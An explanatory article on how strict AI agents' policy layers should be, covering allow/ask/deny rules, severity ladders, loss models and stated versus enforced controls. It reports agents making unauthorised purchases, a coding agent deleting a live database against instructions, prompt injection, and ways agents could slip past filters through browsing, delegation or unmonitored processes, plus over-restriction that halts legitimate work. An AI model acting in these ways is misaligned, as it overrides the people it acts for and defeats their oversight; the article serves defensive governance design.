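# Governance severity: choosing how strict an AI agent's rules should be

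## What governance severity is

Governance severity is how strictly policies restrict an AI agent. It ranges from having no policies to requiring a person to approve every action in advance. Any organisation that lets an agent act for it chooses a level of severity, even if only by keeping the default settings.

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages and making payments. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress that such systems pursue goals over long sequences of actions with only limited or intermittent human oversight. Their mistakes can therefore have more direct consequences than a chatbot's. A chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy misinforms the customer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have transferred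 the money.

Suppose an online kitchen equipment shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the shop's returns period, refunds the $40 and writes a reply. The model proposes the refund by naming a tool ("issue refund") and filling in the details (the order number and the amount). Ordinary software around the model then issues the refund and passes the result back, and the model chooses its next step. Proposing an action is therefore separate from performing it, and much of what follows depends on what an organisation puts between the two.

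The shop does not want its agent to do everything its tools allow, such as using the payment tool to send $4,000 to a stranger. An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take on someone's behalf. The shop might let its agent refund faulty or late goods to the card used to buy them, with a manager's approval for anything above $200. An authority violation is an action that the agent carries out without that authority. Refunding $40 for a kettle that the customer simply got tired of would be a violation, even though the sum is small.

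An agent can produce bad results without exceeding its authority. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Because setting prices was part of Claude's job, a foolish discount was bad work but within its authority. If Anthropic had capped discounts at 10% of the price, the same sale would have been a violation.

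### Allow, ask or deny

A policy layer is a set of rules that an organisation adds to an agent's setup to forbid some actions or require approval for them. For each proposed action, the software either allows it, asks a person, or denies it.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for agents that handle files and commands on a user's own computer. Each rule has an outcome and some tests, which concern the name of the tool, the details of the call and the current state of the session. In the shop, a rule might set the outcome to "ask" if the tool is "issue refund" and the amount is above $50. If the person asked says no, or if the outcome is "deny", the software does not perform the action. It tells the model so, and the model carries on, perhaps by offering the customer a replacement kettle.

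The order in which the software checks the rules also matters. Agentao checks absolute prohibitions first, then restrictions for the particular run, then the organisation's or user's rules, and finally general presets. It applies the first rule that fits, so a permissive rule lower in the order cannot override a prohibition higher up. If no rule fits, Agentao uses the tool's own default, which is either to ask or to allow.

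Severity rises as actions move from allow to ask and from ask to deny. Here are four settings that the shop might consider.

| Proposed action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | allow | allow | allow | ask |
| Refund up to $50 | allow | allow | allow | ask |
| Refund of $51 to $200 | allow | allow | ask | ask |
| Refund above $200 | allow | ask | ask | deny |
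| Refund to an account other than the buyer's | allow | deny | deny | deny |

A severity ladder is an ordered series of settings in which each level keeps the restrictions of the one below and adds more. Level 0 has no policies. Level 3 is the highest because the agent can no longer even look up an order on its own.

Policies can be compared exactly by ranking the outcomes allow < ask < deny. If P(a) is the outcome that policy P gives to action a, then policy Q is at least as severe as P when Q(a) ≥ P(a) for every action a. Many pairs of policies can't be ordered this way. For example, if one policy asks about every refund above $50, whatever the destination account, and another denies refunds to unfamiliar accounts, whatever the amount, neither is stricter than the other. To say which restricts the agent more, someone would have to decide how much each action matters. A ladder avoids this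 problem because each level only adds restrictions to the one below, but any given ladder leaves out many sensible policies.

The ranking is based on the agent's freedom to act, not on the delay each response causes. A denial takes a fraction of a second, while a question that reaches a manager on Friday evening may hold up a refund until Monday.

### Stated and enforced policy

The shop can require a manager's approval for refunds above $50 in two ways. It can write the rule in the agent's instructions, which makes it a stated policy that the model may fail to follow. Or it can program the payment software to hold these refunds until a manager approves them, which makes the rule an enforced policy that applies whatever the agent decides.

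Jin and colleagues do not consider natural-language instructions a reliable security boundary. They treat the model as an unreliable decision-maker, without assuming it is malicious. It may misunderstand a policy or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A customer's email containing the line "the manager has already approved this" is a mild example. In Agentao, prompts may guide the model, but the software around it controls what runs.

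Enforcement also has limits. Jin and colleagues offer no formal proof of safety, and they point out that their system cannot guarantee what an outside service does after it receives an authorised request. Software can check an amount, a date and an account number, but not whether the shop's kettle really arrived cracked. If the agent may refund only faulty goods, a hard cap of $50 still lets through a $40 refund for a perfectly good kettle. Enforced rules prevent violations only where software can test for the boundary. Elsewhere, the shop relies on stated rules and the model's judgement. Two shops could therefore adopt the same table of levels and end up with very different amounts of control.

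### What a comparison of on and off measures

The shop cares about useful work as well as control over authority, because it bought the agent to get refunds done. Useful work means completing legitimate tasks correctly, taking into account the money and time they require. An agent does less useful work if it takes nine days to pay every deserving customer instead of a minute, or if it needs a clerk's attention for each case.

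Over-restriction is an increase in strictness that loses more in useful work than it prevents in harm. In made-up weekly figures for the shop's ladder, going from level 0 to level 1 prevents $900 of wrongful refunds and costs $100 in staff time and lost business. Level 2 prevents another $300 and costs another $200. Level 3 prevents only another $50 and costs another $400, so that last step is over-restriction.

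Now suppose a researcher compares only two states, the agent with all its policies and the agent with none. The policies prevent $1,250 of harm and cost $700, a net gain of $550 a week. That result correctly shows that the full set of policies is better than none, but not that the shop would gain $900 a week by stopping at level 2. An on-off comparison measures only the combined effect of all the layers, so a useful layer can hide a wasteful one. With other numbers, an overbearing top layer could make a good set of basic rules look worthless. This is the basic reason for studying intermediate levels.

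Studies also differ in what they mean by "on". It may mean a single sentence in the instructions or a dozen hard blocks in the payment software. Two studies that both compare policies with no policies may therefore report different results without contradicting each other.

To measure harm by counting authority violations in both states, the researcher also needs one fixed list of what lies outside the agent's authority. If the list came from the policies, an agent at level 0 could never violate anything, and adding rules would appear to create violations. Paying a stranger should count as a violation even at level 0, because the shop never meant its agent to do that.

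### Two older graded scales

The move from a switch to a scale has happened before, in two fields that had little to do with each other.

According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, engineers traditionally studied automation as a binary choice, with each task going to either the human or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offered an influential alternative in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how performance depends on the degree of automation. They listed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and performs it if the person approves; at the next level, it performs the action unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the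 computer acts alone and ignores the person.

The approval step is "ask" in the shop's table. "Deny" has no equivalent among the ten levels, because they describe who performs an action, on the assumption that someone will.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision) and let each stage have its own degree of automation. The refund agent might gather and analyse orders by itself, recommend a refund, and leave the payment to a clerk. No single number on a ten-point list describes that arrangement well. Critics have also objected that the one-dimensional list makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when good design can sometimes increase both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.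 Severity ladders deserve the same caution, because they rank rules on a single scale when rules can differ in many ways.

The other precedent comes from the regulation of business. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that an agency gets the most compliance when it openly displays an "enforcement pyramid". The agency begins with persuasion and, if that fails, moves to a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that takes place there, and most of it should take place at the bottom. The middle steps are needed because a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, so its threats are not very credible. Braithwaite's short account of the theory, also titled *Responsive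 regulation*, gives the working presumption that a regulator should try the lower strategies until they fail. Tax offices can use the same design, and Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes their pyramid as a series of options from the least to the most intrusive.

The pyramid of sanctions is an imperfect model for agents because it orders responses to misconduct, while a policy layer is in place before the agent has done anything. Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid comes closer, since its levels are settings of strictness in much the sense needed here. It covers the regime for an entire industry. The lowest level is self-regulation, followed by "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them and steps in when private enforcement fails. Above that is direct command with punishment at the regulator's discretion,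 and at the top is command with automatic punishment.

The pyramid works largely because firms know about the measures in its upper layers, such as losing a licence, and want to avoid them. This part of the theory does not automatically apply to AI agents, because whether the prospect of stricter rules affects a refund agent is an empirical question. Ordering measures by how intrusive they are is useful either way.

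### Severity of harm and degree of autonomy

The seriousness of a danger and the strictness of the rules that address it are easily confused, but they are separate scales that somebody has to match. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, in a field where the law provides only two punishments. The public considers those punishments right for C and D, but unacceptably harsh for A and B and too lenient for E. The shop would create a similar mismatch if it required a manager's approval for every $5 voucher but forgot to limit refunds of $5,000. Legal risk tiers, such as those of the EU's AI Act, start from the danger, so an organisation still has to decide how strict its rules for a particular agent should be.

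Autonomy is easier to confuse with severity, because it often falls as severity rises. An agent's degree of autonomy is how much it does without a person taking part. Moving an action from allow to ask lowers autonomy because it brings a person in, but moving it to deny involves no one. For example, Agentao's read-only mode denies every tool that changes anything and allows safe reading and searching, so a tightly restricted agent could still go through documents for hours without a single human decision. Jin and colleagues' permission modes, which they call "coarse autonomy levels", mostly set how much authority the agent has.

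Two AI agents that handle refunds can both work under strict policies without either policy being more severe than the other. One agent works at night, when the office is empty, and may issue only vouchers of up to $10, without approval. The other works during the day and may issue any voucher or refund, but a clerk must approve each one. The night agent is freer to issue small vouchers because it needs no approval, while the daytime agent is freer to issue refunds because the night agent can't issue them at all.

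## The case for intermediate levels, and where a simple on or off is right

The consultancy Gartner (2026) says that enterprises treat AI agents as "either locked down or fully trusted", and blames this for failed projects. This is the opinion of a firm that sells advice, but researchers often test governance in the same two states.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), for example, tests shopping agents that can make purchases on their own. Sixteen models each made their decisions twice, once without personal rules and once with a "policy card" in their instructions that described what a particular person would let the agent buy without asking. When the person had not authorised an automatic purchase, GPT-5-mini bought anyway 74% of the time without the card and 20% with it. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate fell from 87% to 48%.

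The card clearly helped, but the comparison can't show whether a stricter card would have helped more, or whether a looser one would have done nearly as well. The measure also counts only unauthorised purchases, so an agent that never bought anything would get a perfect score. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) likewise warns that software guards can keep violations low by ending every risky task.

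Even when researchers count the costs of governance, an on-off result holds only for the amount of governance and the cost they tested. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) reports simulations in which a "persistent" type of agent succeeded 31% of the time without a governor, which is software that intervenes in the agent's actions. With a governor, the agent succeeded 88% of the time when interventions had no cost, but only 19% when they had a cost that the governor ignored. Researchers running an on-off test would therefore strongly favour governance if interventions had no cost, and reject it if they had the ignored cost.

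The agent's success rate was 40% under a governor that intervened less as the cost rose, which was higher than with no governor or with one that ignored the cost. This only partly supports a middle setting, because the agent's success rate was 30%, about the same as with no governor, when the governor intervened at a fixed rate matched to the adaptive one. Intervening less avoided most of the damage, but the gain over the ungoverned agent depended on when the governor intervened. A second, "impulsive" type of agent succeeded 9% to 11% of the time with no governor, with one that ignored the cost, and with one that intervened less as the cost rose.

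*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) argues for graded tests because testing a single locked-down configuration can't show how results change as policies tighten. To their knowledge, their benchmark of coding agents is the first to vary policy severity as the independent variable. One of the earlier studies they cite tested CaMeL, a system that enforces a fixed security policy and needs 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. Because that figure covers only one policy, it doesn't show whether a policy half as strict would add half the overhead or almost none.

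Other papers treat autonomy, which is only part of severity, as adjustable. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) uses a number from 0 to 1 as the "central control variable", setting how much of each kind of task an AI system may handle under the available oversight. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the autonomy spectrum a "governance variable". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow closely from an agent's capabilities.

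### A model of the total loss

The argument for intermediate levels is easier to examine with a small model. Let s be severity, from 0 (no policies) to 1 (a person must approve every action). Let H(s) be the expected harm at that severity, and C(s) the cost in lost useful work, including staff time. If both are in the same unit, such as dollars a week, the total loss is

L(s) = H(s) + C(s).

As severity s increases, harm H(s) falls and cost C(s) rises. If the best setting lies between 0 and 1, the marginal saving there (the harm a little more severity would prevent) equals the marginal cost, so −H′(s) = C′(s), where the prime mark means the rate of change.

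Suppose H = 100e^(−3s) and C = 60s². The first restrictions then prevent a lot of harm and add little to C, while later ones prevent less harm and add more to C.

| Severity s | Harm H | Cost C | Total loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.25 | 47.2 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| 0.52 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 37.2 |
| 0.75 | 10.5 | 33.8 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 |

As s increases, one part of the loss falls at a rate of 300e^(−3s) and the other rises at a rate of 120s. The two rates are equal at about s = 0.52, where the total loss is about 37. A researcher who tests only "off" (s = 0) and "on" (s = 1) sees the loss fall from 100 to 65 and rightly prefers "on". The organisation then saves 35 of a possible 63 units.

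Every setting between about 0.15 and 1 beats full severity, and any setting from 0.4 to 0.65 comes within 3 units of the best result, which is at 0.52. An approximate setting is therefore enough to improve on full severity.

The on-off test can also lead the researcher to reject governance altogether when the problem is only that full severity is too strict. If the cost is 110s² instead of 60s², the loss at full severity is about 115, so the researcher prefers "off", with its loss of 100. Yet a moderate policy of s = 0.4, which the test leaves out, has a loss of only about 48.

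Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, develop a similar model with the scale reversed, from full human control to full automation. They add up the cost of automation, the cost of oversight and the expected loss from failures. The expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation, times the average size of the harm. They prove that if the cost curves and the harm curve are convex (as automation rises, a falling curve never gets steeper and a rising curve never gets flatter), the total is lowest at the level where a slight increase in automation would add as much to some terms as it takes from others. The best level of automation falls if failures become more likely or more serious, or if oversight becomes cheaper.

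Srivastava and Sah don't estimate these curves for any real group of agents. They illustrate the model with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They calculate that the expected loss would have been about $74 million with emergency stops and human approval for unusual orders. This assumes a 15% chance that a failure would have caused harm with those controls in place, so the calculation illustrates the formula but isn't evidence of how well the controls would have worked.

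The argument depends on the shape of the curves, for which there is little direct evidence. Azevedo assumes that doubling the review effort at one point quadruples its cost, because this is a standard assumption in resource allocation theory. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) states that each extra layer of governance "costs more and catches less", but offers no data for it. In Abdullah X's simulated workflows, some rules increased the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation. This is evidence against having no policies, but it doesn't help much in deciding how strict the rules should be. It also doesn't show that the rules have no downside, because the measure leaves out tasks that agents finished by breaking a rule.

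### When one end is best

If the harm and cost curves are both straight lines, there is no case for a middle setting. Let H = 100(1 − s) and C = 60s, so that L = 100 − 40s. Each increase of 0.1 in severity removes 10 units of harm and adds 6 units of cost, which lowers the loss by 4. The best setting is therefore s = 1, with a loss of 60. If C were 120s, each step would add 12 units of cost and remove 10 of harm, so the best setting would be s = 0. In both cases, comparing only s = 0 and s = 1 is enough to find the best setting.

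In some settings, harm may fall in a roughly straight line as oversight increases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shoppers whose AI agents recommend products while a platform and its sellers exploit the agents' weaknesses. Some of the time, shoppers ignore the agent and pick the best product directly. The harm was 37.1% when they never did this and 15.1% when they did it half the time. Each increase of 10 percentage points in how often they did it reduced the harm by between 3.4 and 5.2 percentage points, with slightly larger reductions in the later steps than in the first. If a company pays a reviewer a fixed fee for each purchase reviewed, its costs also rise in a straight line. It should then review either every purchase or none, at least over the range the simulation covers.

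High stakes can make full severity best even when the curves bend. In the first example, the last small increase in severity removes harm at a rate of 15 units and adds cost at a rate of 120. If the harm at every level were a little more than eight times as large, that last increase would remove more harm than it added in cost.

A fixed cost can make it better to have no policies. Suppose the organisation must spend 70 units on an approval system before it can have any policies. The best policy then has a total loss of 107, compared with 100 for having no policies.

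An intermediate level may also consist entirely of on-off choices. In the kitchen shop's ladder, the rules added at level 1 prevent $9 of harm for each dollar they cost, those at level 2 $1.50, and those at level 3 about 12 cents. The shop can decide separately whether to adopt each group, and adopting only the first two puts the agent at a middle level. Azevedo notes that a linear cost of oversight leads to this kind of selection, like filling a knapsack with the items that offer the most value for their weight.

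The shop's returns diminish because of the order in which it adds rules. If it began by requiring approval for every order look-up, the first level would lose money, and a manager might give up before reaching the cheap and useful ban on paying strangers.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

The loss model requires a price for each kind of harm, which many organisations would struggle to set. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that an organisation instead choose how many policy violations it will accept.

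In their framework, software called a policy engine checks each action before the agent carries it out. Each policy is a function that takes in the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and a shared record of what other agents have done. It returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would violate the policy. The earlier steps matter because two harmless actions can be harmful together. The shop's agent routinely reads the customer database and emails suppliers, but emailing a supplier straight after reading the database could leak customers' addresses.

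The engine combines the policies' answers into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If one policy returns 0.1 and another returns 0.2, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. The engine lets the action pass if v is low enough. At a higher value it steers the agent, for example by adding a hint to its instructions or asking a person for approval. Above a further threshold it blocks the action and ends the task. This is harsher than a denial in Agentao, where the model can carry on.

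The organisation sets these thresholds to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit, B. With B = 0.1, it accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment across all its agents. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine could reach zero violations by blocking every task, but the agents would then produce nothing of value. The organisation can adjust severity by changing B, with a lower B making governance stricter.

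A limit on harm still implies a weight on harm relative to cost. In the worked example, capping harm at 20 units requires a severity of about 0.54 and costs 17. A cap of 10 requires 0.77 and costs 35, and a cap of 5 requires almost full severity and costs 60. Tightening the cap from 10 to 5 therefore adds about 25 units of cost to remove 5 units of harm. An organisation that chooses the tighter cap is treating each unit of harm as roughly five times as bad as it is in the loss model, even if it doesn't realise this.

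No experiments support the framework. It also depends on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the actions a policy scores at 0.7 should be violations. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem, because nobody has enough records of agents' actions with reliable judgements of which ones broke the rules. In the system their company, Kyvvu, has built, the scores only indicate how serious a concern is. An organisation can use such scores to make its settings stricter or looser, but it can't yet know how many violations it is accepting.

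### Absolute bans

Some actions may deserve a ban whatever the other rules are. The possible harm can be too large or too permanent for any saving in time to justify it. A person may also have no reliable estimate of the risk, so weighing it against the benefits would give false precision. Attackers can also exploit exceptions. If the shop's agent could pay a stranger "in special circumstances", fraudsters would write emails claiming those circumstances.

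*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole systems. It places agents on a sliding scale, with risk rising as people give up more control, and calls for a ban at the far end. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a less sweeping rule from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers choose among five levels of permitted autonomy, and the company can raise or lower the level later. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, where a person starts every task and can correct its result, the company should not deploy the system without redesigning it. The paper also distinguishes actions that people can undo, such as saving a change to a code repository, from those they can't, such as sending commands to an industrial chemical process.

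These arguments justify banning particular actions or systems, but they don't determine how strict the rules should be for everything else. For example, the shop's ladder denies payments to strangers at levels 1, 2 and 3, but the shop must still decide when a clerk should review an ordinary refund.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) combines the two decisions mathematically. It first keeps only policies with zero probability of ever carrying out an unsafe action, then looks among them for the one that requires the least asking for help and supervision. The ban is therefore a fixed condition, with no exceptions allowed for the sake of reducing requests or supervision. The method works only if at least one policy meets the condition and somebody can specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

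Each extra ban makes the policy more severe, and a long enough list of bans would leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to do. An organisation that calls every undesirable action unacceptable has chosen a high level of severity without comparing it with the alternatives.

### Complete enforcement

McCann makes a different case for a binary view. He argues that every system has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its governance covers. If the two don't match, some actions are left uncontrolled. Suppose a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent could still leak the information by putting it into a web address and opening that address with its browsing tool, which the filter doesn't check. In the shop, a strict limit on refunds would achieve little if the agent could also issue unlimited gift vouchers through a marketing tool.

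Small gaps in enforcement matter more as an agent takes more actions. If enforcement covers 99% of actions and each action independently has the same chance of escaping it, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. McCann calculates this as 63% for 100 actions and more than 99.99% for 1,000. With 90% coverage, an escape within 100 actions is already almost certain. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from closing the final gap, whereas the worked example has diminishing returns. An escaped action may be harmless, so these figures don't measure the probability of harm. But an attacker searching for the gap would find it faster than by chance.

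McCann's remedy is to separate computing from acting. The agent's program can only produce requests, and a single checkpoint decides whether to carry them out. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour will comply with a policy. Checking whether one structured request has the required permission is much easier. McCann reports computer-checked proofs that every action in such a design goes through the checkpoint. He adds that developers would have to rebuild most existing agent systems to use it.

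This is a good reason to treat coverage as a yes-or-no requirement, met only if every payment goes through the shop's payment software. McCann concedes, however, that complete enforcement doesn't show that the policy is correct, and that a system will carry out a bad policy faithfully. The shop still has to choose between level 1 and level 3 of its ladder, because the same checkpoint could enforce either one on every refund.

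A policy engine can also cover less than it appears to. Kaptein and colleagues warn that agents able to write and run code might call outside services directly or start new processes that the engine doesn't detect. They therefore treat full coverage as an assumption about how an organisation has built its system.

### Simple rules and several dimensions

Binary rules are easier to check. An auditor can look up whether a manager approved a $300 refund, but would find it harder to judge whether a risk score of 0.62 should have been 0.58. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies in practice to be simple thresholds, which need few resources to run and are "straightforward to audit". Six of their eight examples return only yes or no.

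An intermediate level can still consist of simple rules. Each row of the shop's table is easy to audit, and so is the record of which level was in force on a given day. The concern applies more to continuous risk scores, because policies can interact in ways that are hard to foresee. If ten policies each return a harmless-looking 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40, which may be enough to stop the agent. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done before letting it block anything. Zheng and colleagues keep to five levels partly because lawyers and risk staff, as well as engineers, have to use them. Both practices work better with a few fixed levels than with a hundred possible settings.

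A single number for severity also hides differences between kinds of control. Srivastava and Sah score three aspects of automation (who decides, how easily a person can override the system and how quickly someone detects a failure) and take the highest score. They reason that one weak control can be enough to let harm through. But scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give a result of 0.9, which stays the same even if a person takes over every decision and the first score drops to 0.

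*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) avoids this by keeping the controls separate and tightening only those that need it, with a floor under each to limit over-restriction. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) finds that, for the most capable models, the form of a policy can matter too, so two policies that look equally strict may not work equally well.

The loss model can handle several dimensions if s stands for a position on one ladder. It then finds the best setting on that ladder, which may not be the best policy available. The shop might do better to ban refunds to unfamiliar accounts and allow refunds of any size to the original card, but none of its four levels combines those two rules.

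## How a ladder of policy layers is built

To build a severity ladder, an organisation first lists what it could restrict. Six dimensions cover most agents: the tools an agent may call, the data it may read or change, the money it may spend, the outside addresses it may contact, the actions that need a person's approval, and the work it may delegate to other agents. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes agents that write and improve programs, with a data restriction that stops them from reading the script that scores their work. Delegation matters because a shop's agent could get around a refund limit by handing the refund to a second agent with its own payment tool. Jin and colleagues deal with this in Agentao by checking the second agent's tool calls too.

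The person building the ladder may not control every dimension. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes a common arrangement: each project chooses its tools, file paths and approval rules, but the organisation sets spending ceilings and data-handling rules that no project can override. A project team can then vary its rules only within those limits.

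Each dimension also needs settings that range from loose to strict. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs its own coding agent, Codex. The agent may contact expected addresses, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't reach blocked ones. A network dimension could therefore range from access to any address, through approval for unfamiliar addresses, to no access. For tools, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) defines five tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, each with a fixed list of permitted tools. An agent whose setup breaks its tier's rules fails to install.

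### Keeping the levels nested

Levels are nested if each one permits only actions that the less strict level below it also permits. An action can be allowed, need approval or be denied, so the builder has to check both the set of actions the agent may take on its own and the set it may take with or without approval. Neither set may gain an action as severity rises.

Suppose one level lets the shop's agent refund up to $50 to any account, and the next lets it refund up to $200, but only to the buyer's card. If wrongful refunds then fall, the shop can't attribute the drop to greater overall strictness, because the rules became stricter about accounts but looser about amounts. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) calls such policies "incomparable". It also measures permissiveness by counting the requests a policy allows. That count would rank any two policies,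 but it gives a payment to a stranger the same weight as an order look-up.

A product with several controls can unintentionally produce settings that can't be ranked by strictness. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for Codex, a sandbox mode that limits what its commands can touch and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. The sandbox modes are read-only, workspace-write (the agent can edit and run routine commands inside the project folder) and full access. With full access, "never ask" is the loosest approval policy. In read-only mode it is stricter than asking on request, because Codex can only read files and has no way to request an edit.

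In workspace-write mode, "never ask" is neither stricter nor looser overall than the policy of asking about untrusted commands. A script that changes project files runs freely under "never ask" but needs approval under the other policy. A command that needs the network, which is off by default, fails under "never ask", but a person could approve it under the other policy.

Agentao's four permission modes don't form a simple ladder either. Full-access mode allows ordinary actions but keeps checks on high-risk ones. Workspace-write mode is stricter. It allows controlled edits to a project's files, asks about broad commands and network use, and denies destructive commands. Read-only mode is stricter still. Plan mode, meant for thinking a task through without side effects, allows planning and safe inspection but denies writes to files and memory. It is unclear from Jin and colleagues' descriptions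 whether plan mode is stricter or looser than read-only mode.

An organisation's own rules can also undo a mode's restrictions. Agentao checks these rules before most of its presets, so a rule that allows network commands overrides the request for approval in workspace-write mode. Two teams that report using workspace-write may therefore work at different levels of severity.

Nesting is easier to guarantee if new layers can only take permissions away. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, the added layer can deny an action, but it leaves any action its rules don't cover to the checks of the program that hosts the agent. It therefore never permits anything the host would have refused. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) makes this a general requirement: no later layer may turn a refusal, or a rule to ask, into permission. It warns that hooks, small programs that run before each action, can override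 a prohibition by returning "allow".

On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an agent's action goes ahead only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A builder can therefore keep the permissions fixed and add only prohibitions at each level. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives examples that could serve as steps, from disabling the refund tool to forbidding every tool call.

### One path through many combinations

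Suppose the shop considers three dimensions: how much the agent may refund, which customer data it may read and which outside addresses it may contact. If each has three settings, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Of the 351 possible pairs of combinations, 162 can't be ranked, because each combination in the pair is stricter than the other on at least one dimension.

A ladder is one path through the 27 combinations of settings. If it runs from the loosest to the strictest and tightens one dimension by one setting at a time, it has six steps and seven levels. There are 90 such ladders, and each leaves 20 combinations untested.

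The path the shop chooses affects what it learns about each rule. Suppose that without any rules the agent would make 12 wrongful refunds a month. Seven are above $200 and go to strangers, four are smaller and go to strangers, and one is above $200 and goes to the buyer. If the shop first bans payments to strangers, the ban stops 11 and a $200 cap then stops one more. If the cap comes first, it stops eight and the ban stops the other four. Both paths stop all 12, but the cap looks nearly useless on the first path and stops two-thirds of the wrongful refunds on the second.

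Some rules work only as a pair. If a shop caps each refund at $200, its agent can still overpay a customer by $450 by issuing three refunds of $150. If the shop instead allows only one refund per order, the agent can still overpay by the same amount in a single refund. The two rules together prevent the overpayment, but whichever the shop adds last will appear to cause the whole effect. To separate the effects, the shop would have to test four settings: neither rule, each rule alone, and both. With six on-off rules there are 64 combinations, which is why most people settle for a ladder.

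Each step should tighten only one dimension if it matters which change caused an effect. The strictest setting that Davidovich and colleagues use tightens network access, file access and system privileges together, so its results can be attributed only to the combination. That is acceptable for an organisation that would adopt all three restrictions or none. Larger steps also require fewer test runs.

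### Choosing which rules to state and which to enforce

Developers already write many rules for agents as plain text. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software projects and classed 64% of the files' 2,116 statements as policies. The share ranged from 0% to 97% across projects.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts rules by how concrete their definition is and how reliably a mechanism can enforce them. Software can check text exactly against a list of forbidden words, but "prevent hateful speech" has no exact definition, so a trained model has to judge each case and will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo accepts both approaches but objects to relying on a model to follow a concrete rule that software could enforce, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Its main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's live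 database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access control could have blocked the command however the agent interpreted its instructions. The shop's limits on amounts and accounts are just as concrete, so they belong in the payment software.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides controls by what happens when an agent breaks them. Breaking a hard control blocks the action or sends the case to a person, while breaking a soft one only produces a warning, which the system weighs with other evidence. The hard controls cover large payments and emails to unfamiliar recipients, and a soft control covers trades in volatile shares.

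Controls labeled "hard" can differ in strictness. The framework gives two hard controls for password and key files: in its table of examples, agents cannot read them, but under its sample rule, they can if a person approves. Some hard controls also rely partly on a language model to decide whether they apply, so the consequence is mandatory but that decision can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues propose the framework but have not yet tested it in use or by experiment.

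A rule in software can still depend on the agent. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the software sends a reply to a customer only if the agent's confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies the confidence score, so an overconfident model passes the check. Kaptein and colleagues point out a similar weakness in systems where the agent itself has to call the policy engine, because it may skip the call.

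Replacing a stated rule with an enforced one changes the rule's form and usually its strictness. An instruction to "ask a manager about large refunds" lets the model decide what counts as large. Payment software needs a fixed threshold, and one of $50 may require approval for refunds that the model would have been right to issue alone. The model also can no longer ignore the rule. If violations then fall, the cause could be the new threshold, the enforcement, or both.

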